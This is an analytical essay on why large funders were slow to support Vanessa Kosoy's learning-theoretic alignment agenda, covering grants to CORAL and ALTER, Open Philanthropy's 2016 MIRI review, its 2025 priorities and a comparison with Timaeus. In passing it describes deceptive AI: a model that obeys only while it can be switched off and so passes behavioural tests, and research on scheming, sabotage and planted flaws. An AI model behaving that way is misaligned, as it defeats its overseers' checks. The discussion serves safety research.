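At its known spending rate of $400,000 a year, CORAL would need about $600,000 for the eighteen months from mid-2026 to the end of 2027. An average Alignment Project grant would cover nearly all of that, so Open Philanthropy's share of the new funding could have been quite small. It would be larger if CORAL planned to hire more researchers, which Kosoy had been trying to do.

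Kosoy's salary reaches her through ALTER, so the same money could appear in the accounts of both CORAL and ALTER and be counted twice in a total of their income.

### Tallinn and Moskovitz

ALTER and CORAL both received money for general support in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, in which Tallinn was the only donor. The fund lists $140,000 for CORAL, through Ashgro, and $60,000 for ALTER, plus a matching pledge of up to $22,000. CORAL's share would have paid for about four months of its work.

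A matching pledge pays out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the donor might add $2 for every $1 the recipient raises, up to the pledged amount. At that rate, ALTER would have needed $11,000 from other donors to collect the full $22,000. In its end-of-2025 update, ALTER was still looking for donations that would qualify for the match. By mid-2026 it named SFF matching grants as one of its main sources of support, so it had evidently found some.

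ALTER received nothing in SFF's main round of 2024. A year later, the mathematicians applied separately from ALTER, and both organisations got money. Applying separately may have made each easier to evaluate, but the panel had also changed.

Several members of the new panel probably knew Kosoy's work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of its twelve Recommenders. They include Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, senior figures at MIRI, which had paid Kosoy for years, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped judge the contest she won in 2018. SFF hasn't said which Recommenders favoured CORAL, so it isn't clear whether any of these three did.

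The panel gave more to some other theorists. John Wentworth's research received $258,000 and the Eisenstat Research Program $593,000. The Recommenders were estimating the value of an extra dollar, and CORAL had recently received a large grant from ARIA, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that they thought less of CORAL.

As of 21 November 2026, neither ALTER nor CORAL was on SFF's list for the 2026 round. SFF warns that the list may not include its latest recommendations, so either could still be added. CORAL also had less reason to apply, because it already had money until the end of 2027.

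About 70 of SFF's roughly 115 entries for 2026 list Dustin Moskovitz as a second donor beside Tallinn. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main source of Open Philanthropy's money through Good Ventures. SFF lists the two men's contributions separately. Its entry for Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematics of agents, reads "$19,000 and $1,000,000", in the same order as the donors' names. The Eisenstat Research Program received $65,000 from Tallinn and $435,000 from Moskovitz.

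It is unclear how Moskovitz came to join the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named only Tallinn as its donor when it invited applications. But the S-Process can easily include several donors, and SFF's 2020 rounds combined money from Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and a fund of its own. Moskovitz also helped fund Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that Habryka announced in 2026. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it uses the same S-Process but is meant to take less of people's time and to run four rounds a year.

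SFF credits these grants to Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, and not to the foundation itself. He is now paying for some alignment theory research on the advice of SFF's Recommenders, though this doesn't show that the foundation's staff have started to favour it. None of the listed money is for CORAL, but the S-Process and Lightcone Commons are both possible sources if it needs more.

The agenda will probably need more funding in 2027. Safeguarded AI is due to end in December 2027, and Ammann wrote in May 2026 that ARIA had already allocated all the money for the part of the programme that includes the theory. UK AISI first said that applications for another Alignment Project round would open in the summer, but it now thinks it unlikely that it will run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants. ALTER expects its funding to last until the end of 2028,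 a year longer than CORAL's, but that money is mainly for policy work, and some of the grants were not yet final in mid-2026.

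## Why large funders stayed away for so long

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an opinion of the LTA, and there is no public record that Kosoy or ALTER asked it to fund the agenda or that it turned them down. Its only known mention of the agenda is in the *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for grant applicants in technical AI safety. The guide cites Kosoy's writing on the LTA as an example of work that explains and argues for a research agenda, alongside essays on interpretability and on controlling untrusted AI. Somebody on the staff therefore knew about the LTA, but the citation doesn't show what they thought of it. Every explanation for the foundation's absence is an inference from how it treated similar research and from what happened later.

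Most other large funders had little chance to fund the LTA earlier. ARIA first invited proposals for this kind of theory in April 2024 and almost certainly signed Kosoy's grant five months later. The Alignment Project launched only in July 2025, according to UK AISI. FTX's Future Fund lasted nine months, and one of its regrantors supported the LTA in that time. The main puzzle is why Open Philanthropy, which had been funding MIRI since 2016, did not fund the LTA directly until about 2025 or 2026.

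### The 2016 review of MIRI

The best evidence that Open Philanthropy doubted this kind of theory is its 2016 review of MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered noteworthy, including Kosoy's unpublished draft "Optimal Predictors", an early version of her work on optimal estimators. Open Philanthropy had therefore assessed her research two years before she published the LTA.

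For the review, two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

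They found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Taken together, it was about what they would expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. Kosoy's draft received "very mixed reviews", but Open Philanthropy published reviews only of the three finished papers, so the reasons for the disagreement are not public.

The advisers also strongly agreed that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) within 20 years. This objection also applies to the LTA, which studies agents in general rather than neural networks. It probably became more persuasive over time. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) described transformative AI as "on the horizon".

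The rest of the 2016 verdict is harder to apply to the LTA. Four of the five results were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check. Kosoy has since criticised logical induction, MIRI's best-known work on that problem, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She shares Demski's concern that it limits bad predictions rather than bad decisions, and objects that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes. Regret bounds address both complaints, but they would not satisfy someone who thought theorems about idealised agents had little to do with real AI systems.

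Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI despite having doubts. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year but gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Some of the reasons for funding MIRI would also have supported a grant to Kosoy. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment, wanted a variety of approaches, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of its advisers. Other reasons applied only to MIRI, such as its early writing on alignment, the researchers it had inspired, and the time its staff had spent on the review.

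A year later the foundation gave MIRI much more, largely because of one enthusiastic review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and both the machine learning community and a close adviser to the foundation considered the reviewer outstanding. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) states that the foundation had found nobody else with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the foundation now saw a better case that the research might prove extremely valuable. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) states that the foundation saw the basic pros and cons in much the same way.

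One exceptional referee could therefore outweigh a lot of scepticism. Kosoy had good references when she applied to the LTFF in 2020, but they came from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers. There is no sign that an eminent machine learning researcher outside that circle recommended the LTA to Open Philanthropy.

### The cost of an informed opinion

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that few people clearly had the right background to assess MIRI's research. It had particular trouble finding an outside reviewer for one of the papers. In its 2025 guide, it warned that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones in several areas, including research on the nature of agency. The LTA belongs at least partly in that area, so this warning is the closest thing to a direct explanation of why the foundation might have hesitated.

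Still, a funder can make a good decision without in-house expertise, although it is harder. It can pay for advice that its staff can't provide, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016, or rely on references, as Habryka did when he recommended Kosoy's grants without fully understanding her agenda.

The time spent evaluating a grant matters more when the grant is small. Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's first grant, or one hour for every $5,000 awarded, not counting anyone else's time. The same effort on a $100,000 grant to Kosoy would have been one hour for every $1,000. Manifund (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy's program officers were responsible for hundreds of grants and were often too busy to give grantees much support, and that Longview, another large grantmaker, rarely considered grants below $200,000. Manifund was raising money for its own regrantors at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise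 the problem.

Open Philanthropy would consider small grants. In 2025 it expected to spend about $40 million in five months on grants "of many sizes", from credits for using AI models to seed money for new organisations. Applicants could begin with a 300-word summary (Open Philanthropy, 2025).

The LTA's budget was not negligible by Open Philanthropy's standards. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (Transformer, 2025) estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. CORAL's annual spending of $400,000 would have been about 3% of that. The size of the grant is therefore a weak explanation for the lack of funding unless combined with the difficulty of the mathematics. A program officer can assess a $100,000 experiment on a language model fairly quickly, but might need weeks to form an opinion of a $100,000 grant for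 infra-Bayesianism.

### The theory that Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals covered 21 research areas. The foundation's favourites included searching for inputs that make language models misbehave, planting hidden flaws in models to see whether safety methods find them, and testing whether a model could sabotage its developers. It thought researchers should answer questions about today's models with experiments wherever possible.

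It did invite some theoretical work. One favoured topic, recommended for people with strong theoretical backgrounds, was estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Researchers would instead try to estimate the probability from the model's internal workings.

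Another area was the inductive biases of neural networks, meaning which kinds of solution training tends to find when many fit the data. Open Philanthropy wanted to know why networks generalise so well, and how likely training is to produce a model that schemes against its developers. It expected theory to become more necessary as AI systems grew more capable, because their possible inputs would be harder to search and their answers might be harder to trust.

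Part of the LTA fits this second area well. Open Philanthropy complained that classical learning theory guarantees much weaker performance than networks achieve in practice, and said that any explanation should discuss what is special about real-world data. One subject Kosoy proposed on Manifund, learning in a world built from reusable parts, might help explain what is special about that data.

Open Philanthropy required researchers to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their theoretical claims. It also preferred early tests, first in toy models and then in language models. CORAL had published no such tests. The foundation was most interested in deep learning theory, which Kosoy had chosen to leave mostly to others. She explained in 2023 that academics were already working on it, and that a breakthrough might help people build more powerful AI before anyone could align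 it.

The rest of the LTA would have had to compete in two areas where the foundation warned of a "high bar" and advised applicants to consider other topics. One was foundational research on agency, which it said had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability". It wanted applicants to have a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects, and preferably some connection to experiments. The other was entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. For these it wanted a specific account of how the work would reduce risk, some feedback from the real world, and ideally methods that could compete with language models on computing efficiency, but many of the LTA's algorithms are too slow to run at all.

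These priorities probably made a grant less likely in 2025, but they can't explain the lack of one in earlier years. Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's theory but still gave it more than $10 million in its 2019 and 2020 grants, while Kosoy and Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism. A general preference for experiments therefore isn't enough to explain why it didn't also give Kosoy $100,000.

The rest of the field had also moved towards working on current models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on improving models by adjusting their outputs, mostly at AI companies. A funder could take this as a sign of where progress is possible, or conclude, as Open Philanthropy did about MIRI in 2016, that it should pay a few people to try something different.

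### Whether Kosoy needed the money, and whether she asked

Open Philanthropy may have thought that other funders were already meeting Kosoy's funding needs. MIRI and the LTFF paid her stipend, and Open Philanthropy was a major donor to both. If it had given her $100,000 that the LTFF would otherwise have provided, the LTFF could have spent that money on its next-best applicant. Open Philanthropy could achieve the same result more easily by giving to the LTFF.

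This explains the period up to about 2021 fairly well, when the main cost was one stipend. It explains later years less well, because the small funders paid for the existing work but did not reliably pay for it to grow. FTX's bankruptcy took away the money for a second mathematician, and ALTER could not afford the research manager it considered critical. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she planned to put considerable effort into expanding the research.

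Money was not the only obstacle to growth. A later review posted with *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the agenda still had more problems ready to work on than competent researchers to tackle them. ALTER's first hire and its prize had both disappointed. A large grant in 2023 might have gone partly unspent, although it could also have paid for training. In February 2025, Kosoy was still gauging interest in a mentorship programme.

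It is also possible that nobody asked Open Philanthropy for money. Manifund described Open Philanthropy's grantmaking as based on applications, so Kosoy may have needed to apply. Her Manifund request does not list Open Philanthropy among her funders, but that doesn't show whether she had applied. The lack of any record of a refusal is weak evidence either way, because funders rarely publish refusals and an applicant looking for other money has little reason to mention one.

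If Kosoy or ALTER did ask, the request may have been hard to assess. Until 2025 the mathematics was one of several ALTER programmes, and one of SFF's evaluators had found that mixture difficult to judge. ALTER (2025) announced a grant from Open Philanthropy that avoided this problem by covering only AI policy. The foundation could presumably have made another grant for the mathematics alone, but somebody would have had to make a separate case for it.

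### Objections to the agenda itself

Even a funder who understood the mathematics might have declined to support the agenda. Critics argue that the first dangerous AI systems will be messy collections of heuristics, like human brains, rather than close approximations of any ideal agent. If you know that a chess opponent roughly follows the best strategy, you can predict that they won't fall for a simple trap. But nobody has a comparably simple description of a language model's goals, so a theorem about ideal agents may be of little help in predicting its behavior.

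Kosoy is looking for a theory of systems that favour simple hypotheses, rich enough to describe the world but practical enough to compute with. She thinks it plausible that deep learning systems already do this, in which case the theory would eventually apply to them. She also argues that theory helps even when nobody calculates with it, just as an engineer who understands heat and entropy will reason better about engines. This is reasonable, but the connection to real systems is still a hope, and Open Philanthropy asked applicants to test such connections.

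Kosoy's broader defence is a plan for the whole field, which *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (Kosoy, 2023) calls the conservative metastrategy. As far as possible, researchers would stop other work on making AI more capable. They would develop the theory until they could propose an alignment method with high confidence, then test it in ways that would do little harm if the theory were wrong. They would return to the theory if a test failed, and gradually try more ambitious tests.

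Kosoy contrasts this with the approach that AI companies say they follow, which is to build a more capable system, align it, check the result and repeat. She objects that discoveries may leak to less careful developers, that capabilities may jump ahead of the methods for aligning them, and that alignment is hard to check. For example, an AI that obeys people only because they could switch it off would pass every test of its behaviour, and people would gradually hand over more of the economy to it until it no longer had a reason to obey. Researchers would need tools that reveal what the AI is trying to do, and she doubts that anyone could trust such tools without a theory of why they work.

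Some critics doubt that Kosoy's theory is possible. She replies that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt at it before trying anything else. That is a good argument for somebody to work on the theory, but it doesn't show that the attempt is likely to succeed. A competent civilisation also might not start with theory, because many engineering fields have made things safe without proving much about them.

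Time is the most serious difficulty. Kosoy acknowledges that the theory has a long way to go, and that her plan could fail if somebody builds dangerous AI before it is ready. Two funders who agreed about the mathematics could therefore make opposite decisions if one expected powerful AI in five years and the other in thirty.

Progress has been slow in absolute terms, partly because so few people have worked on the agenda. Kosoy considers the pace pretty good for the hours invested and says she has met no obstacle that casts doubt on the whole project. She also rejects a claim by MIRI's Nate Soares that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much, because the LTA has many problems that people could work on in parallel. If the remaining work took 100 researcher-years, two people would need fifty years and twenty people would need five. The shortage of suitable researchers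 therefore matters even more.

Another reviewer of her 2023 essay suggested that AI systems might do much of the work. He wrote that people often talk about automating alignment research, but few have thought hard about what the automated researchers should do, and that the LTA's open problems would be good candidates. A different commenter thought safety theory based on AIXI was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automation.

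The objection to worst-case reasoning is that anything might go wrong. Suppose leaving the house is worth 1 to an agent and a fatal accident is worth −10,000. If the agent assumes that an accident is certain, it will never go out. Kosoy answers that the agent assumes the worst only about things it can't learn. It considers many hypotheses, and one of them might limit the chance of an accident to one in a million. Under that hypothesis, going out is worth at least 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so an agent that has learned the hypothesis will go out.

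But learning such a limit may be hard. After $n$ trips without an accident, the agent can be about 95% confident that the risk is below $3/n$, so it would need around three million safe trips to establish from trips alone that the risk is below one in a million. It would instead have to infer the limit from more general laws about traffic or physics. Where it can't, it will be more cautious than most people would want.

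A more damaging objection applies to infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's values depend on which computations the universe is running. The mathematics imposes a monotonicity principle. In simplified form, if $A$ and $B$ are sets of running computations, then

$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; U(A) \le U(B)$$

In the theory, running an extra computation can never make things worse. If a mind in agony is a computation, the agent can't prefer a universe without that mind to an otherwise identical universe that contains it. Most people would prefer the universe without it, so the theory seems unable to represent an important part of human values.

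This is a serious problem for Physicalist Superimitation, which is based on physicalism and is supposed to act on its user's values. The problem does not affect the regret bounds in Kosoy's and Appel's recent papers. Kosoy describes Physicalist Superimitation as a hypothesised protocol and gives priority to the foundations. Her husband, Marcus Ogren, considers it mainly a proof of concept and expects better ideas to follow. He also thinks the LTA is more likely to help by giving other researchers useful ideas and warnings than by producing a provably aligned AI. A funder could accept all of this and still be troubled that the agenda's most developed proposal for aligned AI has such a basic flaw.

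### Why Timaeus raised so much more

The difficulty of the mathematics can't fully explain why large funders stayed away, because another highly mathematical group had much more success with them. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. The group started with $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors in August 2023. Manifund (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. The grant was $160 million, which would cover 400 years of spending at CORAL's rate.

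Singular learning theory applies to models such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner roughly prefers the type of solution with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the solution's average error per example and $\lambda$ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Take a simple solution with $L = 0.50$ and $\lambda = 10$, and a complex one with $L = 0.49$ and $\lambda = 200$. After 1,000 examples they score about 569 and 1,872, so the learner prefers the simple one. After a million examples they score about 500,138 and 492,763, and it prefers the complex one.

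Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient of a real network and look for such switches during training, so Timaeus could test its ideas on existing models, including small language models. The LTA had no comparable quantity to measure in a language model, which is the important difference for a funder. In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy named singular learning theory and invited work on how it differs from real deep learning. It also wanted research on how new structures develop inside networks during training, which is close to what Timaeus does.

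Timaeus also used its first grant to grow into an organisation that could use a larger one, whereas the LTA had the same two main researchers in 2025 as in 2020. Timaeus's experiments and hiring made its progress easier for funders to judge, even if they didn't follow the theory.

Public endorsements probably also helped Timaeus. Two of the first regrantors were Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. Manifund thinks their early public comments helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. Kosoy's request on Manifund received no comments.

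Initial funding does not explain the difference, since Lightspeed's 2023 award for the LTA was more than twice the size of Timaeus's first regrants. The two groups also had similar audiences, and a mathematician who reviewed Kosoy's 2023 essay thought the groups' theories could benefit from each other.

One comparison with an exceptional success is limited evidence. The $160 million went to a merged organisation, and its funders may have been more interested in Resolution's plans than in singular learning theory. Manifund calculated that its $143,000 would have grown 53-fold as an investment, but it did so while raising money for its next round of regrants. Still, the differences in experiments and growth match what Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025, so they plausibly explain at least some of the funding gap.

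### What changed by 2026

ALTER (2026) reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for CORAL, although CORAL's research was still highly theoretical and it was still not a large organisation. The foundation probably made the grant after publishing its 2025 priorities. Doubts about theory, a preference for experiments and the project's small size therefore cannot have ruled out a grant, although any of them could have delayed it or kept it small. The amount is not public, so it is hard to say how far the foundation's opinion had changed.

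Open Philanthropy's eventual funding seems to weaken the idea that large funders stayed away because smaller ones had already met the need. By the time it began giving, CORAL had received money from ARIA, and SFF supported CORAL directly in 2025. If Open Philanthropy had stayed away only because others were paying, it should then have had even less reason to give. It may have wanted to support an expansion that the other funders would not cover, but ALTER did not mention one.

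The difficulty of judging the mathematics fits the order of events much better. By 2025, a program officer at Open Philanthropy could point to ARIA's decision to fund the LTA and to CORAL's peer-reviewed papers without needing to read the proofs. Neither was available in 2020.

Large funders may also have stayed away because nobody had asked them for money, or not in a suitable form. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals made it easy to apply, and CORAL separated from ALTER around the same time. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, about three months before ALTER reported new support for the research team from an unnamed source. The timing would fit a successful application, but Open Philanthropy could equally have approached Kosoy first.
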